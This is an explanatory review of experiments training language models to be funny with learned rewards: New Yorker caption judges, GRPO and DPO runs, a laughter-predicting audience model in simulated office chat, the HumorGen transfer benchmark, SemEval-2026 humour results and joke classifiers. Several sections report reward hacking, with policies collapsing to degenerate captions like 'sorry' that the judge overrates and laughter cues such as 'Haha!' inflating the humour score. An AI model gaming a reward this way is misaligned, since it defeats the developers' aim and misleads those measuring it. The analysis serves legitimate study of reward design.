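One cartoon shows hunters camped on the back of a mammoth. Voters preferred the caption "Pachydermatologists", which combines "pachyderm" with "dermatologists" and works only if the reader sees the hunters as a skin complaint. The other caption was "I prefer it to the spray." The judge scored the voters' choice at −0.86 and the other caption at +0.93, which under the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 86% probability that the other caption would be preferred. Lange calls that caption a generic dermatology joke and treats the error as a failure to use the picture. Other cases are clearer, since the voters' preference here was the narrowest among the ten large disagreements that Lange examined.

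In five of those ten, the judge chose a short, conventional caption over one that depended on a detail of the drawing. It also gave lower scores to captions with dialect, misspellings that were part of the joke, or unusual length. Some captions in the data contained an @ sign, usually followed by the contestant's name. Deleting these tags left the joke unchanged but raised the score by 0.38 on average, about 0.7 standard deviations.

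The headline judge was much worse. It was right on 97.3% of its training pairs but only 56.8% of new ones, so it had mostly memorised the data.

### A plateau, then a collapse

GRPO barely changed the captions. On 47 test cartoons, the judge's average score was 0.847 for the SFT model and 0.847 or 0.848 for every GRPO version. Any two versions wrote identical captions about 70% of the time.

Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, did change the policy. The judge's average score rose from 0.846 to 1.093 when that score was the only reward. But the policy now gave the same caption for all 44 validation cartoons. Depending on the reward, that caption was "sorry" or "myth" repeated, blank space, or "Looks more like an miracle than an miracle". Policies trained with CoVO collapsed at a learning rate ten times lower, although Lange had hoped that CoVO would keep the policy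 from exploiting the judge.

Lange then added junk captions with a score of zero to the judge's training data. The judge's accuracy on human captions fell from 81% to 62%, and strings like "sorry" still beat real captions too often, so Lange abandoned the attempt.

Several checks suggest that the reward was at fault rather than the training algorithm:

- A simple reward for captions above a minimum length rose by 26% in 500 steps, so the GRPO code worked.
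- Removing the KL penalty did not help, and neither did groups of 32 captions instead of eight.
- PPO raised the judge's score by 1.9% within 50 steps and then lost the gain.
- One round of DPO improved CoVO but hardly changed the judge's score (0.845 to 0.851), and further rounds undid the improvement.

HumorGen, a joke-writing project, likewise gained little from further training after SFT.

The training pairs were different, which may explain why the DPO result seems to conflict with the one from 2024. Zhang and colleagues used human captions that people had rated. Lange paired captions written by the policy and used scores from the judge and CoVO to choose the better one, so DPO learned from the same flawed scores as GRPO and PPO. Lange also tried learning rates a factor of ten apart, and a useful one may lie in between.

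### What 46 readers preferred

Lange also had 46 participants rank three captions for each of 20 cartoons, giving 920 rankings. One caption came from the top tenth of human entries, one from the SFT model and one from the GRPO model trained on the equal mixture. The human caption came first in 66.4% of rankings, the SFT caption in 18.9% and the GRPO caption in 14.7%. In pairwise comparisons, the human caption beat the SFT caption 74.9% of the time and the GRPO caption 78.9% of the time. The SFT caption beat the GRPO caption 51.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance.

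The judge, by contrast, had preferred the same GRPO model's captions to human ones about 60% of the time. That comparison was easier for the model because the human captions came from the whole contest, not just the best tenth.

Lange measured how far readers agreed in their rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. It ranged from almost 0 on some cartoons to above 0.6 on others. On the 13 cartoons with more agreement, human captions beat GRPO captions 87.0% of the time, compared with 64.0% on the other seven. Lange attributes low agreement to differences in background knowledge. For example, one human caption about a salt lake in Utah makes sense only to readers who know that people test very fast vehicles on salt flats. The contest's humour also did not appeal to everyone. When asked whether they had found a funny caption for every cartoon, 26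 of the 42 people who answered said they had not.

### Incongruity without resolution

According to Lange, the plateau occurs because both rewards measure incongruity but not whether anything resolves it. In one headline about Puerto Rican migration and Florida politics, changing "Florida" to "tree" gives "tree politics", which is odd but has no second meaning. The judge predicted a rating of 2.94, but people gave it 0.4. In another headline, Donald Trump presses a red button and a butler brings him a Coke. Changing "Coke" to "comb" makes it a joke about Trump's hair. People rated it 2.6, but the judge predicted 0.23. The trained policies overused the hair joke, and had German police avert a "major terrorist toupee".

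For CoVO, the explanation follows almost directly from the formula, which gives a high score to any caption that is improbable and still about the cartoon, whether or not it makes sense. A model can also easily write surprising captions that aren't witty. In human captions, a typical token was about 26 times less likely than the model's first choice, compared with 5.5 times in the SFT model's captions. GRPO on originality alone raised the model's ratio to 5.8. Making the SFT model choose its words more randomly raised it to 8.3, but the judge's score fell slightly. The relevance term, V, could not make up for this because it was about −2.37 for human captions and for every version of the model.

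The caption judge fits the theory less well. It scored conventional lines above odd ones, the opposite of rewarding incongruity, and its high scores for "sorry" are unrelated to incongruity or resolution. The headline examples come from the 25 largest errors of a judge that was barely better than chance. The ablations suggest that the reward is responsible, but none of them made the reward better at detecting resolution while keeping everything else the same.

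Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*. They trained models to reason about what is out of place in a cartoon and how a caption explains it, then used GRPO to reward correct choices between captions. Their largest model, with 72 billion parameters, picked the crowd's favourite of two captions 76.1% of the time, up from 55.6% before training. Non-experts picked it 65.6% of the time.

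It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from reasoning about resolution. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on examples of such reasoning raised its accuracy only from 55.1% to 56.9%. GRPO alone reached 59.0%, and GRPO after training on the examples reached 58.2%. The full training method, which also included pretraining on discussions of cartoons and guides to caption writing, reached 64.4%.

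The skill transferred to different material. On one task from YesBut, a collection of two-panel comics, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 75% without any training on those comics. But in these tests the model had to choose an answer, and Vural and colleagues offer only sample outputs for caption writing.

### Small models, missing pictures and noisy votes

Lange's models were small, and larger ones do better at this task. In the 2024 comparisons, GPT-4o beat mid-ranked contestants 87% of the time, compared with 26% for the original Mistral. Larger models can also be better judges. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions ranked by the contest's voters. Its accuracy at picking the caption voters preferred for new cartoons rose from 67% with prompting alone to 79.4%, and to 82.4% when it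 also received written explanations of the jokes, compared with an average of 78% for five experts.

GPT-4o learned a good deal about this audience's taste from rankings alone, which counts against Lange's claim that the judge was shallow because its data ranked captions without giving reasons. But GPT-4o may have had background knowledge that BLIP-2 lacked, which would support Lange's further claim that a judge of humour needs to know about the world.

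The lack of pictures explains less. Lange's judge had access to the cartoons and still made its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo judged 67% of pairs correctly from a text description, while its vision version judged 60.5% correctly when given both the description and the cartoon. Better descriptions help a little. Zhou and colleagues found errors in 23.5% of the machine-written descriptions, and correcting those errors raised accuracy by one to three points.

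Lange's policies often failed to use even the description they were given. Lange classified 1,400 captions for two cartoons. About a quarter could have gone with any cartoon, and half mentioned something in the scene without addressing what made the scene odd. A version of the generator that took images as input did no better, but it had only half as many parameters.

Noise in the votes matters most when captions are close in quality. In comparisons of captions ranked 30–39 with captions ranked 300–309, Zhou and colleagues' best model was right 63.2% of the time and the experts 61.6%. Eight captions from one policy may well be that close, which would help explain why GRPO had so little to learn from at the safe learning rate. But noisy votes can't explain why "sorry" beat real captions. That fits better with the suspicion from 2024 that a judge trained only on captions people submitted may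 be badly wrong about anything else.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using their fine-tuned GPT-4o to improve caption writing, but they did not train a policy with it as the reward model. Its accuracy was also measured on human-written captions, so a policy may be able to exploit its errors just as easily.

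## Humour in conversation, scored by predicted laughter

Unlike captions, most remarks in an ordinary conversation don't have to be funny, and someone who joked in every sentence would soon be tiresome. But a conversation has a listener who may laugh, which a caption contest lacks, so a developer can reward a model for that laughter instead of asking a judge how funny each reply is.

Researchers at MIT first tried using laughter as a reward with real people. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) rewarded small dialogue models for several signs of enjoyment in users' messages, including the number of times a user typed "ha". Laughter was extremely rare, so the models had little to learn from. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues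 (2020) reported that models trained only to make users laugh became unusually supportive and cheerful. Paid testers rated one of these models 2.53 out of 7 for quality and the model it started from 2.65, a difference well within the margin of error.

A simulated listener can react to every reply, so feedback is no longer scarce. *RLVER* (2025) uses a simulated user's emotion score to reward empathy. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) similarly rewards humour by the probability that a language model acting as the audience will laugh next.

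### Office chat with no request for jokes

Larson's policy is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. It chats with a larger Qwen model about a shared office task, such as sorting a supply closet or debugging a spreadsheet. The prompt specifies natural replies of one or two sentences and doesn't mention humour. On scheduled turns, the larger model is told to tease the policy, make a joke, complain, swear in frustration or point out something odd, which gives the policy a chance to be funny.

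After each reply, a third model, GLM-4.5-Air, continues the conversation as the other participant. The probability that its continuation starts with laughter determines the humour score, which Larson calls taste. The policy also earns reward for staying close to the recent conversation and for not reusing words from its own earlier replies. It loses reward for Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters and for text between asterisks, which chatbots often use for stage directions. The total reward is the sum of these terms, averaged over the conversation, and GRPO compares eight conversations at a time.

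For evaluation, Larson multiplies the terms instead:

C = F · (1 − S) · (1 + 0.5T) · B

- F is the fraction of the policy's replies that are sufficiently on topic.
- S is the highest self-repetition score in the conversation.
- T is taste, averaged over the policy's replies.
- B is 1 if every reply passes the format checks and 0 if any reply fails.

Larson calls C "certified retention", although it doesn't measure whether users stay.

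T is the average over replies of (L + 18.4) / 18.4, where L is the natural logarithm of the predicted probability of laughter and negative scores count as zero. A reply scores 0 if the probability is about one in 100 million and 1 if laughter is certain, and each hundredfold increase in probability between them adds 0.25. In the first training run, L averaged about −14.3 both before and after training, which corresponds to a probability below one in a million and a T of about 0.22.

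A policy can raise C far more by avoiding mistakes than by being funny. If nine of ten replies are on topic, S is 0.2, T is 0.22 and every reply passes the format checks, then C = 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.11 × 1 = 0.799. If T rises by 0.015, the improvement Larson later set as a target, C rises only to 0.805. If a single Chinese character appears in one reply, C falls to zero.

### A measure of surprise that accepts nonsense

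Larson also considered rewarding wit more directly. A model predicts an ordinary reply, then one with a twist. A sentence encoder, which represents a text as a list of numbers so that similar texts lie close together, compares the policy's reply with both predictions. The reply passes if it is far enough from the ordinary prediction and closer to the one with a twist. The second condition is meant to ensure that the surprise makes sense, much like the resolution in the theory of humour that Lange drew on.

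Larson tested the measure on 50 witty replies and 50 replies whose words were in random order. It passed 12 of the witty replies and 13 of the shuffled ones. The encoder is probably why the measure failed to separate them. In *SenTest*, Chavan, Patankar and colleagues (2023) found that two related encoders gave a sentence and its shuffled version very similar representations. If an encoder mostly captures which words are present, a shuffled witty reply is about as close to the predicted twist as the original.

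Larson's fix was a fluency check, which scores text by its probability under a chat model. It perfectly separated real from shuffled text on the same set of replies. But it can't distinguish witty replies from dull ones, and the surprise measure had already rejected 38 of the 50 witty replies. A later version that combined the two measures blocked the shuffled text but also rejected some witty replies, perhaps because wit often depends on improbable wording.

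With or without the fluency check, the surprise measure also failed two broader tests. It did not agree closely enough with a separate adjudicator or distinguish well enough between replies in the same GRPO group. Larson used neither version in training.

### Laughter as bait

Predicted laughter had a different weakness; it rose when the policy's own reply contained laughter. When Larson added "Haha!" to the reply in 500 stored conversations, the log probability of laughter rose by an average of 6.36 nats (natural log units), which multiplies the probability by about 580. That raises the reply's taste score by about 0.35, more than 20 times the improvement Larson hoped to get from training. Adding a laughing emoji raised the log probability by 5.75 nats.

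The first repair deleted the policy's laughter from the copy of the conversation that the audience model reads, leaving the conversation itself unchanged. The copy still contained the partner's laughter, which also raised the policy's score. Larson scored the same conversations with and without the partner's laughter. Keeping it raised taste by 0.102 on turns that followed a laugh from the partner. On turns with no earlier partner laughter, the difference was only 0.002.

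This affected the training signal. Across 12,800 training conversations, the partner's laughter predicted differences in taste within a GRPO group better than any other feature Larson measured. The measured features of the policy's own replies together explained only 1.2% of those differences. The policy often earned a higher humour score because its partner had laughed, regardless of what the policy had written.

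Larson then deleted laughter from both speakers' messages and tried 14 laughter cues on the repaired scorer. Nine of them, including "lol", "heh" and "lmfao", now had almost no effect. "(laughs)" still added 2.06 nats, down from 7.11. Three emojis and the emoticon "xD", which were missing from the list of cues to delete, still added between 4.4 and 5.6 nats.

The repair may also delete useful evidence. If the partner laughs because the policy has said something funny, that laugh is a sign of success. Larson acknowledges that laughter cues may also amuse people, but did not test this. Mitschke, Ziereis and colleagues (2025), in *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies*, found that participants rated jokes as funnier when they heard someone else laugh.

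Larson found these weaknesses by editing conversations, and there is little sign that the policy learned to exploit them. Across about 150,000 of its replies, the most common of the four cues missing from the list appeared at most 15 times per 16,000, and the others almost never appeared. The policy's own laughter rate was 6.0% after the last training run, compared with 5.4% for the base model. Dantuluri's joke writer, however, learned without help to put the laughing emoji after every sentence. Larson's runs were only 200 steps each, and the policy might still learn to exploit the weaknesses in a longer run.

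### Three training runs

Larson trained the policy three times with LoRA, starting the second and third runs from the result of the previous one. The project log recorded the targets before each run began. For evaluation, the trained and base models held conversations from the same new starting points, 500 for the first run and 1,000 for each later comparison. The table gives the trained model's average gain over the base model.

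| Run | Gain in C | Target | Gain in taste | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0593 | 0.03 | almost none | none |
| Second | 0.0257 | 0.03 | 0.0032 | 0.015 |
| Third | 0.0903 | 0.02 | 0.0092 | 0.015 |
| Third, first replication | 0.0951 | 0.02 | 0.0148 | 0.015 |
| Third, second replication | 0.1092 | 0.02 | 0.0086 | 0.015 |

Taste made up 30% of the reward in the first run. Larson raised its share to 60% in the second to see whether the policy could learn humour when humour made up most of the reward, but the run missed both targets. When Larson rescored the same conversations with laughter deleted from both speakers' messages, the small gain in taste fell from 0.0032 to 0.0001, while the gain in C hardly changed.

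The third run kept the same weights but used the repaired scorer, new training conversations and a LoRA adapter of four times the rank, which gives training more parameters to adjust. Because several things changed at once, it is impossible to tell which of them mattered. The average C rose from 0.6516 to 0.7419, and the number of conversations that scored zero fell from 184 to 110. However, Larson had defined success as meeting both targets, and the run missed the one for taste.

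In the replications, Larson tested the same trained model on two more sets of 1,000 conversations. Zero scores fell from 201 to 113 in one set and from 193 to 105 in the other, so the gain in C is unlikely to have come from a lucky choice of conversations. However, Larson repeated only the evaluation, and a second training run with the same settings might turn out differently.

Taste missed its target in all three evaluations, once by only 0.0002. But the gains were all positive and averaged about 0.011, so training probably had a small effect. The average gain is equivalent to 0.2 nats on the logarithmic scale, which raises the predicted chance of laughter by about a fifth.

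### What the gain in C consisted of

About a quarter of the first run's gain of 0.0593 came from better scores in ordinary conversations, meaning the 335 of 500 pairs in which neither model scored zero. The trained model's average advantage in those pairs was 0.0210, which adds about 0.014 to the overall average because they are only two-thirds of the total. Larson puts the share at about a third by comparing 0.0210 directly with 0.0593, and attributes the rest of the gain to 25 fewer zeros.

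In the third run, the average C excluding zeros was about 0.80 for the base model and 0.83 for the trained one. The drop of 74 in the number of zeros therefore accounts for about 0.059 of the 0.0903 gain, or roughly two-thirds. The same calculation gives about three-quarters and two-thirds for the replications.

Most of the avoided zeros seem to have been format failures. In the first run, conversations that failed the format checks fell from 106 to 81, and this drop of 25 matches the number of zeros avoided. In both replications of the third run, replies failed roughly half as often as the base model's did. The largest part of the improvement thus seems to be that Qwen less often switched to another script or used asterisks, which has nothing to do with humour.

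At average scores, taste accounts for only about 3% of the total gain in C. Taste rose by 0.0092, but this gain counts at half weight and is then multiplied by the other terms, so it adds about 0.003 to C.

Even that small gain may reflect friendliness rather than humour. When Larson added "Nice!" to replies as a comparison, the unrepaired scorer gave them an extra 1.19 nats, while "Okay." made no difference. Adding "Nice!" to one reply in six would produce the average gain in taste. The models that Jaques and colleagues trained on real users' laughter also became more cheerful. Larson monitored the policy's laughter, the variety of its wording and its remarks to the audience, but reports no measure of cheerfulness.

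Noise in the scorer could help explain why taste improved so little. When Larson sent the audience model 200 requests at once, its scores for the same conversation typically differed by about 1.5 nats from one attempt to the next. These errors largely average out over the thousands of replies in an evaluation, but during training they make it harder to tell which of eight similar conversations was the funniest. The actual runs sent only 24 requests at a time, and Larson did not measure the noise with that few.

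### A caption judge, one reader and no audience

As an alternative to predicted laughter, Larson trained a small judge on ratings from the New Yorker caption contest. It learned to rank captions for new cartoons, but its rankings of conversational replies tended to be the opposite of the audience model's. Larson read pairs of replies that the two ranked differently. When one reply seemed better, it was more often the one the audience model ranked higher. This is weak evidence that a judge trained on captions can't be used unchanged for conversation, since it rests on one reader, who was also the paper's only author. The exchanges were repetitive, and in some pairs Larson found neither reply funny.

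No human readers compared the trained model with the base model. The taste score in the evaluation came from the same audience model as the taste reward, so there was no held-out judge. The gain in C carried over to new office conversations, the weakest form of transfer, but Larson did not test the policy on other kinds of conversation or on existing humour benchmarks.

Human ratings of funniness would be needed even if the audience model predicted laughter perfectly. According to *Neuroanatomy of Shared Conversational Laughter in Neurodegenerative Disease*, people laugh about five times in ten minutes of conversation, usually after fairly mundane remarks, and sometimes almost automatically because someone else has laughed. The audience model may therefore be imitating human listeners realistically when it responds to the partner's laughter. A policy could make such a listener laugh more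 often through pleasant conversation, without saying anything witty.

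## Joke writing tested on new kinds of prompt

A model trained to write jokes about news headlines may have become funnier in general, or it may only have learned a routine for headlines. The joke-writing projects described so far could not show which, because they tested each model on the same kind of prompt it was trained on. *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) trained a small model on headlines and pairs of words, then tested it on other kinds of prompt, such as "My printer hates me" and "Bureaucratic nostalgia".

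### Six personas and one judge

The training jokes came from two larger models, Kimi K2 and Qwen2.5-32B, writing in six comic personas. The Neurotic worries about a tiny detail, the Cynic attacks hypocrisy, the Observer picks at everyday oddities, the Wordsmith makes puns, the Optimist finds silly silver linings and the Absurdist follows dream logic. There were four jokes per persona for each of 1,200 prompts, or 24 candidates per prompt. Llama 3.3-70B then ranked each prompt's candidates by comparing every pair, which took about 330,000 comparisons in total.

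Ajayi and Mitra first trained Qwen2.5-7B with SFT on the ten top-ranked jokes for each prompt. They then trained two further versions from that model. One used DPO on pairs of a top-five joke and a bottom-five joke, and the other used all 24 jokes with a method they call offline GRPO.

All three versions therefore learned from one judge's preferences. Neurotic jokes won 63.4% of their comparisons and absurdist ones 55.8%, but wordplay won 34.9%. For a headline about Denzel Washington no longer watching films, in the judge's favourite joke Washington's television rehearsed monologues and earned a nomination for "Best Supporting Flatscreen". A dry one-liner about Washington being tired of seeing himself on screen ranked 23rd. GPT-4.1 showed a similar preference for absurdity in agg's experiment.

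### Why offline GRPO is weighted imitation

Ajayi and Mitra considered it too expensive to have the judge score new jokes at every step, as in ordinary GRPO, because every score would require a round of comparisons. They reused the rankings of the fixed pool instead. Each joke's advantage A is still its rating relative to the group, but the method turns the advantages into weights:

wᵢ = exp(Aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Aⱼ)

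loss = − Σᵢ wᵢ · log π(yᵢ|x)

Every weight is positive, so the model learns to imitate every joke in the pool, including the worst. A joke with an advantage of −1 has about a twentieth of the weight of one with +2. Ordinary GRPO would instead make the −1 joke less likely. The model also never writes its own jokes during training, so the method amounts to SFT with unequal weights.

Offline GRPO made the jokes worse by the judges' standards. Ajayi and Mitra attribute this to the median advantage of −0.479, which they say led training to penalise weak jokes more than it reinforced strong ones. But adding the same number to all 24 advantages leaves every weight unchanged, so it doesn't matter how many of them are negative. More likely, the jokes got worse because the method made the model imitate the fourteen jokes per prompt that SFT had left out.

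One of their experiments fits this explanation. They replaced the advantages with evenly spaced ones, from +1 for the best joke to −1 for the worst. This flattened the weights, so those fourteen jokes got about a third of the total weight, and the model's rating on headlines fell from 1093 to 955.

DPO made no clear difference. It reused the rankings that had already selected the SFT data, so it added little new information. What the model did learn from DPO may not have carried over even to new pairs of jokes. A model identical to its reference model has a DPO loss of log 2, or about 0.693. The loss ended at 0.512 on the training pairs but never fell below 0.742 on held-out pairs. If the reference was the SFT model, as is usual, the model had learned the judge's verdicts on particular jokes without getting better at telling good jokes from bad ones.

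### Eight kinds of prompt

For the test of transfer, Ajayi and Mitra built the Humor Transfer Bench, which has 50 prompts in each of eight domains:

- surprising facts
- everyday complaints
- abstract concepts
- quotations, such as a remark by a fridge
- scenarios, such as a vampire working in HR
- analogies
- direct instructions to joke about something
- news headlines

Headlines match the training data, and Ajayi and Mitra classify direct instructions as close to it. The task is always to write a joke, so the benchmark tests new kinds of input but not new kinds of writing, such as stories or conversation.

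Two AI judges compared jokes from 15 models, two at a time. The table gives each model's rank, with its Elo rating in brackets. A model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of their comparisons.

| Model | 50 contest headlines, Llama judge | Transfer Bench, Llama judge | Transfer Bench, Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 (1379) | 1 (1336) | 1 (1268) |
| HumorGen, SFT | 4 (1140) | 3 (1128) | 5 (1132) |
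| HumorGen, DPO | 5 (1135) | 4 (1124) | 4 (1138) |
| HumorGen, offline GRPO | 6 (1090) | 7 (1071) | 8 (1080) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 (1248) | 8 (1059) | 10 (1035) |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 14 (673) | 14 (643) | 13 (703) |

SFT transferred well by these judges' standards. With the Llama judge, the SFT model scored 467 points higher than the untrained model on headlines and 485 points higher on the Transfer Bench.

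Ajayi and Mitra report no results by domain, but their totals show that at least some of the gain came from unfamiliar formats. Each model took part in 5,600 comparisons, 1,400 of them on the familiar formats, headlines and direct instructions. The SFT model won 3,565 under the Llama judge, so even if it won all 1,400 familiar comparisons, it still won about 52% of the rest. The untrained model won only 818 comparisons overall, so it won at most about 19% of the rest. The SFT model could still have failed in one of the six unfamiliar domains, since the totals combine them.

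The two judges put 98 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order (Kendall's τ = 0.87). This agreement is limited evidence that the order is right, because the Llama judge had also picked the training jokes, and the second judge, Qwen2.5-72B, belongs to the same family as the trained model and one of its teachers. The judges may also make the same mistakes, as AI judges often do. The Llama judge labelled about 85% of the winning jokes absurd.

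A model can carry a habit over to new kinds of prompt as easily as a skill. When Ajayi and Mitra trained the SFT model further on 998 jokes by the comedian Shaun Eli, its rating fell from 1084 to 653. In all five sample outputs they print, the retrained model answers a headline with a riddle beginning "Why did".

### What three human raters could show

Three master's students in computer science or AI also compared 60 pairs of jokes, without knowing which model wrote each joke. All the jokes were about headlines, so no person rated the model on the new kinds of prompt.

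The students were unanimous on 31.7% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random votes. The Llama judge agreed with the majority on 35 of the 60 pairs (58.3%). Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in eight, though Ajayi and Mitra describe the result as well above chance. Only five pairs compared SFT with DPO, and another five compared SFT with the untrained model. The evidence that HumorGen is funny on unfamiliar prompts therefore comes entirely from AI judges.

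### A contest decided by human votes

The 1,200 training prompts came from a contest at SemEval, a yearly series of shared tasks in language technology. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 1*, report that 37 teams submitted systems. Each system wrote jokes about recent headlines or jokes containing two rarely paired words, which made it hard to reuse existing material. Members of the public and paid annotators then chose the funnier of two jokes. Systems share a rank when the votes show no statistically significant difference between them, according to the contest's results page (MWAHAHA, *Results*).

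The organisers' baseline, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, tied for first place in every part of the contest. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine of the 33 systems shared first place in English. The baseline had the highest rating of the nine, 1081, and the lowest was 1034. With that gap, the baseline would beat the lowest-rated of the nine only about 57% of the time.

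One team trained its joke writer with GRPO, using its own joke-rating model as the reward, and considered the results funny. But no entry in any part of the contest did significantly better in the votes than the baseline, which was a simple prompt to Gemini.

Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, selected from many candidate jokes instead. They had Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 build lists of associations and combine them into 50 candidates per prompt. A language model then compared pairs of candidates on 17 features, such as wordplay or a clear punchline. A simple regression, fitted to human votes on other jokes, used those comparisons to predict which joke people would prefer.

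Unlike GRPO, this method doesn't change the writer's weights, so the writer can't learn to exploit the rating model. The same was true of best-of-N sampling in the caption experiments. The method does require writing 50 jokes to keep one. Tikhonov and Ivanov were in the group that tied for first in English and Chinese, and in second place in Spanish. But their English rating was 1041, 40 points below the baseline's. They argue that selection is now the bottleneck in computer humour, but their contest result doesn't show that their selection helped.

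Šuppa and colleagues also tied for first without training any weights. Their system planned each joke, wrote 12 versions, criticised them and picked one. Its rating was 42 points above the baseline's in Spanish and 36 points below in English, but neither difference was statistically clear.

Fine-tuning could also reach the top group. *SLPGFJWUInsa at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Abbas and Abdul Rauf, 2026) describes a model trained on a mixture of AI-generated and human-curated jokes. The model's English rating was 1080, almost exactly the same as the baseline's. Abbas's system had come first outright in an earlier trial round, scoring 1282 to the baseline's 1096, according to *Results of the Eval Trial phase*, posted on the organisers' mailing list (semeval-2026-task-1-humor-gen, 2025).

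HumorGen's AI judges rated a joke model that Abbas had published for the same contest much lower, ranking it between 12th and 14th of 15. On headlines, the Llama judge's ratings imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro would beat Abbas's model 93% of the time. The published model may not be the version that entered the contest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is not the contest's baseline. Still, the contrast is large enough to cast doubt on how well HumorGen's AI rankings predict human voters' preferences.

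### Recognising a joke and writing one

Any model that rates jokes, whether to supply a reward or to select finished jokes, has to recognise humour that was not in its training data. In *One Joke to Rule them All?*, Turgeman, Shani and Shahaf (2025) tested this with four collections of English text: humorous questions about Amazon products, one-liners, satirical headlines from The Onion, and dad jokes from Reddit. Each collection also contained unfunny texts. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Llama 2, to label texts as funny or not, then tested them on collections they had not been trained on.

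Before training, both models did about as well as guessing. After training on one collection, Mistral was 91–97% accurate on new texts from that collection and 51–75% accurate on the other three. The best result on a different collection came from training on Amazon questions and testing on headlines.

More varied training helped a little. With the total number of examples held constant, training on three collections instead of one raised average accuracy on unseen types by 1.88 percentage points for Mistral and 4.05 for Llama 2. Mistral's gain came entirely from adding the second collection.

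Mistral models trained on dad jokes scored 68–71% on the other types, but those trained on one of the other types scored only 51–62% on dad jokes. More varied training made this worse. Turgeman and colleagues suggest that dad jokes cover a wider range of humour, including puns, irony and short narratives.

The choice of unfunny examples may matter just as much. The one-liner collection contrasts jokes with news headlines, proverbs and ordinary sentences, so a model can often tell them apart by style. For dad jokes, GPT-4 Turbo made the unfunny versions by changing each joke as little as possible. For example, it turned "Why can't milk cartons walk? Because they lactose" into a question about milk containers, with the answer that they lack appendages. To tell the two versions apart, a model has to detect either the pun or some trace of GPT-4 Turbo's editing. A model that had learned only the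 traces would be unlikely to do well on the other collections, because GPT-4 Turbo had not edited their texts.

A model that predicts which of two jokes people prefer transfers less easily to new audiences. Tikhonov and Ivanov trained their preference model separately on votes from Reddit, from paid assessors and from visitors to their own joke-comparison site. The Reddit version was right on 83% of Reddit pairs but only 51–52% of pairs from the other two sources, where guessing would give 50%. The version trained on paid assessors' votes transferred better, scoring 72% on Reddit pairs and 66% on pairs from the comparison site. A reward learned from one audience may therefore be almost useless for another.

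Writing a joke is a different skill from recognising one. Recognising a joke can take only a single clue in the finished text, such as a pun or a satirical tone, while writing one means finding a text that works among countless possible ones, most of which are not funny. Lange's caption judge, for example, was fairly good at recognising the better caption, but training against it did not produce funnier captions.

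A recogniser used only as a filter still needs to be very accurate when good jokes are rare. Suppose one in ten of a model's jokes is funny, and the recogniser correctly classifies 75% of the funny jokes and 75% of the unfunny ones. Out of 1,000 jokes, it will accept 75 of the 100 funny ones and 225 of the 900 unfunny ones, so three-quarters of the accepted jokes will be unfunny. If the recogniser supplied the reward instead, the 225 unfunny jokes would get the same reward as the 75 funny ones, and training would make both kinds more common.

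## Neutral answers learned from 300 rated examples

Neutrality is a more promising target for a learned reward than humor, because people who can't agree on whether a joke is funny may still agree on whether an answer takes sides. In *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025), Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues used only 300 rated answers to train a Google model to respond neutrally to questions on contested topics such as gun regulation and the death penalty. The model did as well on new topics as on the ones in its training data. It has about 20 billion parameters, and the paper's first version, *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), identifies it as PaLM 2.

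### Wikipedia's policy as a training target

The researchers started from Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, which requires editors to describe disputes without taking part in them. Editors must attribute opinions to the people who hold them, state undisputed facts plainly and avoid judgemental language. They must also give each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources, so an article can't present Holocaust deniers and mainstream historians as equal sides.

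Hoffmann and colleagues dropped much of that last requirement. They wanted to reduce polarisation by helping readers understand why people hold the views they do, so their version doesn't rank scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones, and a peer-reviewed study can appear on equal terms with a widespread moral conviction. They also gave up completeness and limited answers to one or two paragraphs, because readers prefer short answers.

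Treating both sides equally would be hard to defend on a question such as whether the Earth is flat, so the team left out topics with a scientific consensus and topics that put some people's dignity in question. The remaining topics were ethical disputes that divide the American public. This makes balance a more reasonable target, but it also means the model saw no examples of questions where it should not balance two sides.

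### Scoring answers from 0 to 5

Four writers in Brazil, France and the United States wrote questions and answers on 89 topics. They researched each topic, criticised one another's drafts, and dropped an answer if they still disagreed after two rounds of revision. They also wrote deliberately biased answers, alternating between views they held and views they opposed. Writing the neutral answers caused every writer some distress, but they enjoyed writing the biased ones.

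Three to five people then scored each answer from 0 to 5, and the average became its final score. Four answers about the US drinking age show how the scale works:

- An answer scored 0 for protesting that 18-year-olds can buy a gun, vote and die for their country but can't drink.
- One that scored 2 was calmer, but mentioned only the movement to lower the age and the many countries where it is 18.
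- One that scored 4 gave both sides, with a simple argument for each: adults who can vote should be able to have a beer, and young people need protection from alcohol.
- One that scored 4.33 also explained the current law, the possible effects of alcohol on the developing brain and the legal meaning of adulthood.

The score doesn't depend on how loaded the question is. The answer that scored 4 was a reply to someone who wanted agreement that the drinking age should never be lowered.

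Of the 300 answers, 172 had an average score of at least 3 and so counted as neutral. About three-quarters of individual scores were within half a point of the answer's average, and nine-tenths were within one point. These raters agreed much more closely than the people Ziegler and colleagues asked to pick the most cheerful story. But each person's score was included in the average it was compared with, and the paid raters had practised on half of the dataset before scoring the other half. Many answers were also easy to rate, since 220 of the 300 scored at most 1 or at least 4.

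### A small reward model and a head start

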